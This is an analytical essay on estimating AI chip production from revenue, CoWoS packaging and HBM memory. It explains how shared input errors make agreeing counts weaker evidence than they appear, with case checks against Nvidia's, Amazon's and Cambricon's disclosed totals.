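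The TPU revenue count has large uncertainties that the packaging and memory counts do not share. If Broadcom's margin were 55 per cent instead of Epoch AI's central estimate of 60 per cent, the same revenue would correspond to 12.5 per cent more chips, but the other two counts would not change. If those counts used suppliers' figures for the shares of wafers and memory that go to TPUs, and they agreed with the revenue count, that would be some evidence that the margin estimate was about right. It would be much weaker evidence about packaging yield.

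The TPU mix is another large uncertainty in every count. Epoch AI believes that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's make both for several quarters. An analyst who puts the switch in the wrong quarter could assign most of that quarter's chips to the wrong generation. Even after talking to experts, Epoch AI puts production in the first quarter of 2026 at 29,000 to 229,000 v6e chips and 232,000 to 399,000 of the more expensive v7.

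### Inputs that affect only one count

The following inputs are separate as long as the analyst has not calculated them from another count:

- **Revenue count:** the seller's revenue from AI chips after removing networking and other products, the extra revenue from complete servers, reported selling prices, and Broadcom's margin on TPUs.
- **Packaging count:** the capacity of the CoWoS lines, how much of it TSMC uses, the designer's share of the wafers, and the size of the interposer.
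- **Memory count:** the size of the HBM market, the designer's share of it, memory yield, and the amount of memory in storage. The HBM price is also separate when the revenue count uses reported chip prices.

The H200s that Nvidia made for China in early 2026 are an example of a separate error. Nvidia had produced about 250,000 by March, according to IFP, whose industry sources said the American company Amkor was doing most of the packaging. A memory count would include all of these chips, but a count based on TSMC's own lines would miss those that Amkor packaged, and a revenue count would miss any that Nvidia had not yet sold.

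Inputs that the counts do not share can also produce much larger disagreements. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. At 16 packages per wafer and a 90 per cent yield, they would make 11.5 million to 12.2 million chips, about twice the 5.9 million that Epoch AI calculated from memory wafers for the same year. The gap could arise because Nvidia will not use all the wafers for AI chips, because Rubin needs a larger interposer than Blackwell, or because Nvidia's share of the world's HBM is well above the 52 per cent that Epoch AI assumed. These causes are more likely than a different packaging yield, which would do little to close the gap because it would move both counts. The HBM price cannot explain the gap, since this memory count did not start from dollars.

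## How much is agreement worth when errors are shared?

Suppose a revenue count, a packaging count and a memory count of one company's output all come within a few per cent of 5 million chips. If their errors were independent, the match would be strong evidence that the true number is close to 5 million. But if one wrong input had raised all three counts by 20 per cent, they would match just as well. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and simple statistics show how much evidence the counts provide together.

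### Shared and separate errors

The formulas behind the counts multiply and divide, so their errors are easiest to handle as logarithms, which add. The error of count i is:

eᵢ = ln(estimated chips / actual chips)

An error of 0.10 means that the count is about 10 per cent too high. Each error has two parts:

eᵢ = a + bᵢ

Here a is the shared error, which is the same in every count, and bᵢ is the separate error, which affects count i alone. Comparing two counts means subtracting one from the other:

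e₁ − e₂ = (a + b₁) − (a + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

An error shared by two counts cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other. A small gap between the counts is therefore evidence that their separate errors are small or happen to be similar, but it gives no information about the size of the shared error.

### The effective number of counts

Let A be the standard deviation of the shared error and B that of the separate errors. (The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and its square is the variance.) If the two parts are unrelated, each count has a variance of A² + B², and the correlation between the errors of any two counts is:

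r = A² / (A² + B²)

Averaging n counts reduces the separate errors but leaves the shared one as it was. To find the variance of the average, call the variance of a single count σ². The sum of n counts contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of independent counts would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent counts that would be as accurate as the n correlated ones:

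effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu trace this formula to Clemen and Winkler's 1985 paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which described the resulting upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many counts an analyst adds.

If the shared error is 15 per cent and the separate errors are 10 per cent, each count has a total error of about 18 per cent, and r is 0.0225 / 0.0325, or about 0.69. Three such counts are worth about 1.26 independent ones. Their average has an error of about 16 per cent, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would calculate about 10 per cent. Only the shared error changes in the table; the separate errors stay at 10 per cent.

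| Shared error | Typical gap between two counts | r | Effective number of three counts | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0 | 3.00 | 6% |
| 5% | 14% | 0.20 | 2.14 | 8% |
| 15% | 14% | 0.69 | 1.26 | 16% |
| 30% | 14% | 0.90 | 1.07 | 31% |

An analyst who saw only the gaps between the counts could not tell which row applied. If they judged accuracy from the scatter of the counts, they would estimate an error of 6 per cent in every row.

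In the 15 per cent case, assuming independence also makes the stated range too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the true number 95 per cent of the time will contain it only about 80 per cent of the time. A range based on the scatter will contain it about half the time.

More counts of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand would leave an error of 15 per cent. Halving the shared error would reduce the error of the three-count average from 16 to 9.5 per cent. Adding a fourth count that also has an 18 per cent error, but shares none of it with the others, would reduce the average's error from 16 to 12 per cent if the analyst weighted the counts properly.

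The correlations need not all be equal. Suppose the packaging and memory counts correlate at 0.9 with each other but at only 0.2 with the revenue count. If all three are equally accurate, the formula still works for their simple average when it uses the mean correlation of 0.43. The three counts are worth about 1.6 independent ones.

### How strongly errors correlate in other fields

Measuring r for chip counts would require many periods whose true totals later became known, but companies rarely publish totals. Research on forecasters and AI models gives some idea of how high r might be.

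Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. In economic modelling, correlations between experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Such figures can overstate shared error, because two accurate forecasters will also agree. But the explanation Broomell and Budescu quote also applies to chip analysts: experts often use the same data and similar methods, and they read one another's reports.

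Researchers can measure shared errors more directly in tests of AI models, where they can compare the answers with known values. Some of these tests use Fermi estimates, which, like chip counts, often multiply several rough figures. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between the logarithmic errors of such estimates. At those levels, three estimates would be worth between 1.03 and 1.25 independent ones.

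Combining different language models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between models' errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across four comparisons. In one comparison, averaging 15 models did not reduce the bias at all, although it would have cut it by a factor of almost four if the models' biases had been independent. Removing questions whose official answers looked doubtful made little difference. One possible cause of the shared errors is that the models had learned from similar text.

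Repeating a method is worth even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated ratings of the same items by the same model. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123. An analyst who reruns a packaging count with small changes similarly gains little independent evidence.

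Averaging can also create false confidence. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 but whose random errors are independent. Averaging their judgments reduces the random error to 29 per cent of one evaluator's, but it reduces the bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel's judgments therefore become much more consistent but not much more accurate.

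### Inputs that affect the counts unequally

So far the shared error has been the same size in every count. In practice, an error x in a shared input moves each count by x times that count's elasticity, E. The gap between two counts is then:

e₁ − e₂ = (E₁ − E₂)x + b₁ − b₂

An error in a shared input cancels in a comparison of the counts only to the extent that it changes them equally. The table shows approximately what happens when one input is set 10 per cent too high. It uses the elasticities from the previous section and assumes that the chip's price comes from a cost model and that the memory count starts from a dollar figure. In the last row, the analyst uses the designer's share of CoWoS capacity in both the packaging count and the estimate of packaging cost.

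| Input set 10% too high | Revenue count | Packaging count | Memory count | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | +8.5% | +10% | +10% | +9.5% | 1.5 points |
| Share of the larger chip | −6% | −3% | −4% | −4.3% | 3 points |
| HBM price | −6% | 0 | −10% | −5.3% | 10 points |
| Designer's share of CoWoS capacity | −2% | +10% | 0 | +2.7% | 12 points |

The yield error changes the average about six times as much as it changes the largest gap. The error in the CoWoS share moves two counts in opposite directions, so it widens the gap and partly cancels in the average. If errors like this dominated, the correlation r would be negative, and two counts with r = −0.2 would be worth 2.5 independent ones.

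The pattern of gaps between the counts can narrow the possible causes but cannot identify one. If the memory count is low, the revenue count is somewhat low and the packaging count is normal, an error in the HBM price is a plausible cause. But separate errors of 10 per cent could produce the same pattern by chance, so the analyst would need to check the price against another source.

### When counts agree too closely

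Counts that each have their own errors should differ. If each of three counts has an independent error of 18 per cent, the highest will be about 30 per cent above the lowest on average, in logarithmic terms. The chance that all three will be within 2 per cent of one another is about 1 in 300. Even if most of the error is shared, as in the example with 10 per cent separate errors, the chance is about 1 in 90.

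A match that close could be luck, or the analyst could have overstated the separate errors. The counts could also share more inputs than the analyst realised, or someone could have adjusted one count to match another. Suppose the analyst initially gave such an adjustment a 10 per cent chance, and expected adjusted counts to match within 2 per cent four times out of five. After seeing the match, the analyst should raise that chance to about 96 per cent if the alternative is three independent counts with 18 per cent errors, or to about 89 per cent if the alternative is the shared-error example.

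An analyst can adjust a count toward the others without being dishonest, by searching for mistakes while it disagrees with them and stopping once it agrees. Each correction may be reasonable, but the final agreement is partly a result of when the analyst stopped.

Researchers have also found shared errors in panels of AI models that judge answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges with a mean error correlation of only 0.206 were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they agreed unanimously.

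### Robustness and its illusions

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several independent methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described four steps for establishing robustness. Researchers use several independent methods, look for results that stay the same across them, work out the conditions under which they do, and explain any cases in which they do not. An analyst who stops once three chip counts match has done only the second step and has assumed the independence that the first requires.

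Wimsatt's argument for robustness rests on probability. If each of three independent methods has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. But suppose half of each method's 10 per cent risk comes from one shared assumption. All three fail if that assumption is wrong, so the chance that all three fail rises to at least 5 per cent, about fifty times as high.

Wimsatt called the result of wrongly assuming independence "illusory robustness" and gave an example from biology. Almost all of a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups, predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. The modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics, and many of their simplifying assumptions differed. Then the biologist M. J. Wade tested group selection in flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection between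 individuals.

Wade went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. Wimsatt wrote that such a coincidence "cries out for explanation", and suggested that the modellers had all thought of groups as mere collections of individuals. A thirteenth model built in the same way would probably have agreed with the first twelve. The experiment revealed the problem because it did not depend on the same assumptions.

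### What partly dependent evidence adds

A second count still helps. In the example with a 15 per cent shared error, averaging two counts reduces the error from 18.0 per cent to 16.6, and averaging three reduces it to 16.1. Averaging more counts cannot reduce it below 15 per cent, because they all share that error. A second count can also expose large separate mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point in a revenue figure.

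Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that repeated reports from one unreliable instrument can support a hypothesis more strongly than reports from two independent ones. In their example, a hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true and predicts a result that occurs 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The instrument that looks for the result has only a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random 20 per cent of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for one report from each of two instruments. Repeated positive reports suggest that the instrument is reliable, because a random one would be unlikely to give two in a row.

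However, a wrong input in a chip count, such as a packaging yield, does not vary at random from one count to the next. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) proposes treating unreliable sources as biased in a fixed direction instead, and *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier) extends the idea. The table applies both approaches to Bovens and Hartmann's numbers.

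| Evidence | Unreliable instrument reports at random | Unreliable instrument always gives the same report |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 65% | 65% |
| Two from the same instrument | 80% | 65% |
| One from each of two instruments | 77% | 77% |

If an instrument's bias is fixed, a second report from it adds nothing. Claveau and Grenier proved that, in this model, reports with independent reliability always give more support than reports with shared reliability, all else being equal. They also found other cases in which varied evidence gives less support, and called the general preference for variety an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

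Neither approach fits chip counts exactly. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both treat an unreliable instrument as giving no relevant information. A yield estimate that is 8 per cent too high is biased, but a count that uses it still narrows the range of possible chip totals.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that more agreement can reduce confidence. If an instrument is probably unreliable, and unreliable instruments usually give positive reports, a second positive report from it about a different prediction may mainly suggest that the instrument is unreliable. Close agreement between chip counts can likewise make an analyst doubt the methods more than it supports the number.

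Full independence may be unattainable for any set of models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argued that one prominent defence of robustness relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that is not achievable. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that models with the same robust result violate that condition, but replies that this does "not negate the epistemic benefits" of showing robustness. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, proposes a different standard, based on the view that varied evidence is valuable because it rules out competing explanations.

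Schupbach's approach suits chip counts because it focuses on which specific errors agreement can help rule out. A packaging count that matches a revenue count can help rule out a large error in the selling price, but not one in the product mix.

### Two tests for shared error

An analyst can estimate the effect of a known shared input by changing it in every count at once. For comparison, suppose a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects the ten in series. Every resistor has the same error from the reference, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm, compared with about 0.32 ohms if the errors were independent. The technician can find this uncertainty by the same method, treating the reference value as an input of its own and working out how a change in it affects the total.

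For chip counts, the test has three steps:

1. List every input that appears in more than one count, including inputs used to calculate prices or market shares.
2. Change one of them by a plausible amount and recalculate all the counts that use it.
3. Record how far the average moves, as well as how far the counts move apart.

Changing packaging yield by 10 per cent in all three counts moves their average by about 9.5 per cent, as in the table above. Changing it only in the packaging count would move the average by 3.3 per cent. Simulations can understate the effect in a similar way. If a program draws a separate yield for each count, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the resulting error in the average is about 5.5 per cent. Drawing one yield and using it in every count gives the correct 9.5 per cent.

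The analyst can then average the results. If packaging yield, the product mix and the HBM price could each be wrong by 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, these three inputs give the average an error of about 12 per cent. If the errors all pushed the average in the same direction, they would add up to about 19 per cent. This could happen with a new generation of chips if the analyst assumed too high a yield, too low an HBM price and too small a share for the larger model.

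In the second test, the analyst takes one source at a time and replaces every number that came from it, or was calculated from its numbers, with figures from elsewhere or with wide ranges. This test can find links that the first one misses, because two inputs with different names may come from the same newsletter or research firm.

Suppose three counts give 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 million chips. One research firm supplied the product mix for the revenue count and the designer's share of wafers for the packaging count. Without that firm's figures, the revenue count might range from 4.3 million to 5.8 million and the packaging count from 3.5 million to 6.5 million. The agreement within 4 per cent would depend mostly on one firm being right. If the memory count took its share of HBM from the revenue count, its range would widen too, and there would be no independent count to check the other two against.

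The same applies to published totals. If an analyst lowered a chip's assumed price to match a total the company had announced, removing that total means restoring the original price.

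## Do published cross-checks compare independent estimates?

Epoch AI has published a detailed comparison between its chip counts and the supply of packaging and memory. As of late November 2026, its component model covered Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon through the fourth quarter of 2025. For each designer, the model gives the CoWoS wafers and HBM used each quarter. Epoch AI says the annual figures line up with "several independent analyst and industry estimates".

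However, the model works backwards from chip sales, which Epoch AI mostly estimated from revenue. A comparison with an outside figure is therefore useful only if that figure does not also depend on revenue. The best evidence comes from the few totals that Nvidia and Amazon have announced, which reveal errors that would not have shown up in the other comparisons.

### From sales to wafers

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips sold in each quarter, shifts most of them to the previous quarter to allow for the manufacturing lag, and adds chips that were made but not sold. It then converts chips into components using their specifications and yields, and divides the result by an estimate of total supply.

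The table shows Nvidia's use of CoWoS in the second quarter of 2025. The sales figures come from a table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026. The wafer figures use the layouts described earlier, with 16 Blackwells per wafer at an illustrative 90 per cent yield and 28 Hoppers at 97 per cent.

| Chips | Packaged in the quarter | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells sold that quarter or the next | 809,000 | 56,200 |
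| Hoppers sold that quarter or the next, including H20s | 223,000 | 8,200 |
| H200s that stayed in stock | 261,000 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,293,000 | 74,000 |

That is about half of TSMC's estimated capacity of 149,000 wafers for the quarter. The count for four-fifths of these chips comes from dividing Nvidia's revenue by a price. If the true price of a Blackwell were 10 per cent lower, the same revenue would mean 11 per cent more Blackwells and about 6,200 more wafers. An outside estimate of Nvidia's wafers could reveal such an error, unless it was also based on Nvidia's revenue and a similar price.

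### Banks and research firms

The next table compares Epoch AI's results with outside figures. JP Morgan and Global Semi Research estimated wafers, TrendForce estimated shares of the HBM market by value, and SEMI VISION, the newsletter that Nenni reposted, forecast shares of CoWoS demand.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
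| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | −27% |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | −16% |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |
| Nvidia, share of CoWoS, 2025 | 59% | 63% (SEMI VISION) | −7% |
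| AMD, share of CoWoS, 2025 | 8.6% | 8% (SEMI VISION) | +8% |
| Nvidia, share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) | +1% |
| AMD, share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) | −30% |
| Google, share of HBM, 2025 | 8% | 9% (TrendForce) | −11% |
| Amazon, share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) | −25% |

Half of the figures agree within 8 per cent. They agree best for Nvidia, which matters most because it uses more CoWoS and HBM than the other three companies combined. For Google, the two outside estimates for 2025 differ by 20 per cent, so no estimate could match both closely.

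Some of the Google comparisons also compare different groups of chips. JP Morgan's figures cover all of Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, which Epoch AI notes could include Meta's custom chips. Epoch AI also reports that its 13 per cent share for Google matches SEMI VISION's, but Nenni's post gives SEMI VISION's 13 per cent figure for Broadcom. If TPUs used 90 per cent of Broadcom's wafers, Google's share would be 11.7 per cent in SEMI VISION's figures, and its 2025 wafer count would be about 86,000 in JP Morgan's. The exact match with SEMI VISION would become an 11 per cent difference, and the 16 per cent gap with JP Morgan would shrink to 6 per cent.

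Estimates of different quantities can also match closely by coincidence. DIGITIMES forecast that Nvidia would need 380,000 wafers of CoWoS-L, the process used for Blackwell chips, in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia that year is 377,000 wafers, but it includes CoWoS-S wafers for Hopper chips. The 700,000 H200s left in stock would alone have needed roughly 25,000 CoWoS-S wafers. Excluding CoWoS-S, Epoch AI's figure is at least 7 per cent below the DIGITIMES forecast.

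JP Morgan's estimate for Nvidia matches Epoch AI's, but the bank's method is unpublished. The match is good evidence for the revenue-based count if the bank estimated wafers from TSMC's orders, but much weaker evidence if it started from its own forecast of Nvidia's sales.

An older JP Morgan forecast is a reason for caution about the bank's later estimate of 192,000 wafers. According to TrendForce, the bank expected TSMC to produce 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s in 2023 and, with more CoWoS capacity, 4.1 to 4.2 million in 2024, or about 6 million in total. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate for the same two years is 3.6 million H100s and H200s, or 4.6 million with the versions for China. Chips still in production at the end of 2024 would probably explain only part of the gap. The later estimate may be much better, because the bank could have seen Nvidia's results by then, but using those results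 would also make the estimate less independent of revenue.

SEMI VISION's shares have a different weakness, because Epoch AI also relies on the newsletter for TSMC's total capacity. Suppose the newsletter calculated that total by adding up the expected orders of TSMC's customers, and underestimated every order by 10 per cent. Its capacity figure would be 10 per cent too low, but its shares would still be correct. If Epoch AI's wafer counts were also 10 per cent too low, dividing them by that capacity would give the same shares, so the comparison would not reveal the error in the counts.

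SEMI VISION published its forecast shares at the end of 2024, more than a year before the component model appeared, so it could not have adjusted them to agree with the model. The forecasts could have influenced Epoch AI, however, because its TPU cost model uses reports of how TSMC allocates CoWoS capacity. Those reports affect the TPU price, the number of TPUs and the number of wafers that it then compares with other allocation reports. The effect is small, because packaging makes up only about 15 per cent of a typical chip's component cost.

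The HBM comparison provides some evidence about memory prices, which Epoch AI uses to calculate each designer's share. If the average price is about $15 per gigabyte, an analyst who used $17 would put Nvidia's share at 79 per cent instead of 69, well above TrendForce's 68. However, TrendForce appears to base such shares partly on how many chips it expects each company to make. Epoch AI's and TrendForce's figures differ by a quarter or more for AMD and Amazon, whose shares are smaller and harder to guess from general market knowledge.

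Epoch AI also compared its estimate of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer supply with SemiAnalysis's. It divided TSMC's revenue from these wafers by an assumed price of $20,000 each, and its estimate was 4 to 13 per cent higher in every quarter of 2025. Random errors would probably have made it higher in some quarters and lower in others, so Epoch AI suggests that the average price may have been above $20,000.

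### The supply ceiling

The strongest argument for the component model is that its estimates of wafer and memory use could have exceeded the supply that existed. Epoch AI found that the four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the following quarter. For 2025 as a whole, it puts the chance that their estimated use exceeded supply at about 0 per cent for CoWoS and 5 per cent for HBM.

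The table shows how the 2025 results would change if the counts for all four designers were higher or lower by the same percentage.

| Change in all four chip counts | CoWoS capacity used | HBM supply used |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | 61% | 63% |
| −15% | 74% | 77% |
| None | 87% | 90% |
| +10% | 96% | 99% |
| +15% | 100% | 104% |
| +30% | 113% | 117% |

Supply therefore limits how far the counts could be too high, but it is a much weaker check on how far they could be too low, because a count 15 per cent lower would also have looked possible.

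Even so, the ceiling helps to test prices. The cost-based price of $28,500 for a Blackwell gives 30 per cent more chips than a price of $37,000. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 3.2 million Blackwells in 2025, so the lower price would add almost a million chips to the count. They would raise the use of CoWoS capacity from 87 to about 97 per cent and, with 240 gigabytes of memory each, the use of HBM from 90 to about 101 per cent. Exceeding the estimated HBM supply is only a modest reason to prefer the higher price, since that estimate could easily be wrong by a few per cent.

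The ceiling is less precise for a single quarter. The reported range for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 extends 7 per cent either side of its midpoint. With estimated use at 98 or 99 per cent of capacity, a small error in either the chip count or the capacity figure would push estimated use above 100 per cent. Epoch AI points out that a result above 100 per cent does not necessarily mean the chip counts are wrong.

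The model leaves about 13 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 unassigned to any of the four designers. SEMI VISION expected Marvell, Intel, Xilinx and smaller customers to account for 14 per cent of demand. Some of that demand may belong to the four designers, because Marvell helps Amazon make Trainium chips and AMD owns Xilinx. Even so, other customers, rather than idle capacity, could explain most of the unassigned share.

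Changes in modelling assumptions can also move the remainder by several percentage points, even without new information about TSMC's output. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the same four designers used more than 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025. It has since changed how it treats production times and inventory, among other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives roughly 80 to 85 per cent once the shortage had eased.

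Epoch AI links the HBM remainder of 36 per cent in late 2024 to Chinese stockpiling. But the remainder was about a third in every quarter of 2024, since the four designers used only 64 to 68 per cent of HBM. Its value did rise at the end of the year, by roughly $1 billion, as the market grew. The fall to 15 per cent after US export controls took effect is better evidence of stockpiling, because an error that stayed the same from quarter to quarter would not have caused it. China had been a major buyer throughout 2024, which could also explain why the remainder was already large before the final rush.

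### The H20 write-down

A different kind of check starts from Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of unsold H20s. Epoch AI used its estimated manufacturing cost to convert that amount into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as outside reports of how many H20s the export rules had affected. Epoch AI treats the match as support for its cost model.

This check is useful because it does not use a selling price. It combines an audited figure from Nvidia with a chip count from another source to get an implied cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per H20. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates a cost of $3,480 for the H200, a more capable chip from the same generation.

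The outside count could have come from someone with access to Nvidia's orders, or from an analyst who divided the same $1.9 billion by a similar cost. In the second case, the match would show only that the two cost models were alike. The match also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia's whole write-down was for finished chips. If a fifth of it was for memory and half-finished chips, the number of finished H20s would be about 520,000, outside the reported range.

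Even a sound match would test only the total cost. Memory is the largest part of that cost, so overestimating the HBM price by 10 per cent would lower the calculated number of H20s by about 6 per cent, from 650,000 to roughly 610,000, which is still within the range. Overestimating the packaging yield by 10 per cent would raise the number to about 705,000, just above the range, but also overestimating the HBM price could bring it back within the range. The H20 uses the older CoWoS-S process, so the check provides no evidence about Blackwell yields.

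The write-down also affects the supply ceiling. At 28 packages per wafer, 650,000 H20s would have needed about 24,000 CoWoS wafers, almost all between October 2024 and March 2025. That is about 10 per cent of TSMC's estimated capacity for those six months. Without them, the four designers would have used around 88 per cent of capacity instead of 98 or 99. The finding that TSMC's lines were nearly full therefore depends partly on the H20 cost estimate.

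### Nvidia's totals for Hopper and Blackwell

Huang's announcement in October 2025 is a better test, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped. Epoch AI compared the announced totals, which exclude China, with its own estimates for the same period.

| Generation | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
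| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The combined total is very close only because the overcount for one generation offsets the undercount for the other. Comparing only the totals would make the model seem much more accurate than it was.

The Blackwell error is also larger than the published uncertainty suggested. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range for each chip in each quarter, and even if Blackwell sales had been at the top of that range every quarter, the total would have been only 2.97 million. Huang could have rounded up, since 5.5 million dies or more would round to 6 million, but Epoch AI thinks the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down.

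Epoch AI's possible explanations are that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, that cheaper versions of Blackwell made up more of the sales than it assumed, or that its Blackwell prices are too high.

The first explanation can account for about half of the gap. In the model, revenue from Hoppers outside China was about $126 billion, or roughly $29,300 per chip. Moving the revenue from the extra 300,000 Hoppers to Blackwell would shift about $8.8 billion. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,200, that revenue would represent another 220,000 chips and raise the Blackwell total to 2.76 million. For the total to reach 3 million, the average price would also have to be 8 per cent lower, at about $36,000. If the model's revenue split is correct, the price would have to be 15 per cent lower, at about $33,200.

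None of the earlier comparisons would have revealed this error. The missing 460,000 Blackwells would have needed about 32,000 CoWoS wafers and $1.75 billion of HBM. Even if TSMC had packaged all of them in 2025, the four designers would have used only about 92 per cent of CoWoS capacity and 95 per cent of HBM supply.

Outside estimates would not have settled the matter either. With the extra chips, Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity in 2025 would have been about 63 per cent, matching SEMI VISION's forecast, which suggests that the count was too low. But its share of HBM would have been about 74 per cent, further from TrendForce's 68, which suggests that the count was about right.

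### Why a total cannot be used twice

The Hopper figure is closer to Nvidia's total partly because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions. In January 2026 it found a bug that had made Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended, which lowered the chip count. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative Hopper count ended up almost the same as before the fix.

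Revenue from complete servers was another reason to raise the prices, but a total that helped to set a price cannot also test the result. For any revenue R and announced total T, there is a price that makes the count match:

P = R / T, so N = R / P = T

Epoch AI's count of Hopper chips is close to Huang's, but this does not show that either the revenue or the price behind it is right. Epoch AI's revenue figure for Hopper is 26 per cent higher than Huang's, and its average price is about 17 per cent higher than the $25,000 that Huang's totals imply. The two differences mostly cancel, leaving a count only 8 per cent higher than his. At Huang's average price, Epoch AI's revenue figure would have given about 5 million Hoppers.

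The fitted price also affects later comparisons. If Epoch AI had used $25,000 for every Hopper, its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2024 would have risen from 187,000 to about 204,000. It would then have been 6 per cent above JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000 instead of 3 per cent below it. An analyst could reasonably have called either result a match, so the comparison does little to show which price is better.

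Blackwell is the fairer test, since the changelog mentions raising prices only for the H100 and H200. The model's estimate is within 8 per cent of Nvidia's total for Hopper, which influenced the model's prices, but is off by 15 per cent for Blackwell. Epoch AI says that Nvidia's disclosures "corroborated" its estimates, but this is too generous for Hopper. If Epoch AI now lowered its Blackwell prices to bring its estimate up to 3 million, its estimates would probably improve, but it would need a new total from Nvidia to test them.

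Something similar happened with Cambricon, though the outside estimates came from analysts. The company's annual report implies that it produced about 25,042 chips of all kinds in 2024. Epoch AI treated all of them as Siyuan 590s because analysts had estimated 25,000 to 26,000 of that model, then described the match as close agreement. If 5,000 of the chips were small embedded ones and Cambricon sold only the other 20,000 or so as 590s, the average price of a 590 that year would have been about 58,000 yuan instead of 46,560. The apparent 26 per cent price rise in 2025 would then almost disappear.

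### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon is the clearest case of a company later contradicting an estimate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by early January 2026. It put this at about half of all the Trainium2s in use, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch AI wrote in a note in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million.

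In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had forecast a much lower figure. Based on TSMC's allocation of CoWoS wafers, it expected 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, or 1.4 million if the wafers it expected to go to the next model, Trainium3, were used for Trainium2 instead. You et al. thought that this "now looks like an underestimate", but still used it to argue against totals of 4 million or more.

In February 2026 Amazon said that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". To compare this with Morgan Stanley's forecast, an analyst has to add chips made in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times 2024 production, so the forecast implies a cumulative total of 1.38 million to 1.75 million. The lower figure is within 2 per cent of Amazon's, and the higher one is 25 per cent above it.

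Two assumptions made the data-centre estimate almost 80 per cent too high. Epoch AI later reduced its estimate for the two sites at the end of 2025 to about 1.03 million chips and, if that is right, the original figure was 26 per cent too high. The sites also held about 74 per cent of Amazon's total, rather than the assumed half. With the revised data, the data-centre method gives 1.9 million chips (range 1.3 to 2.7 million). Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

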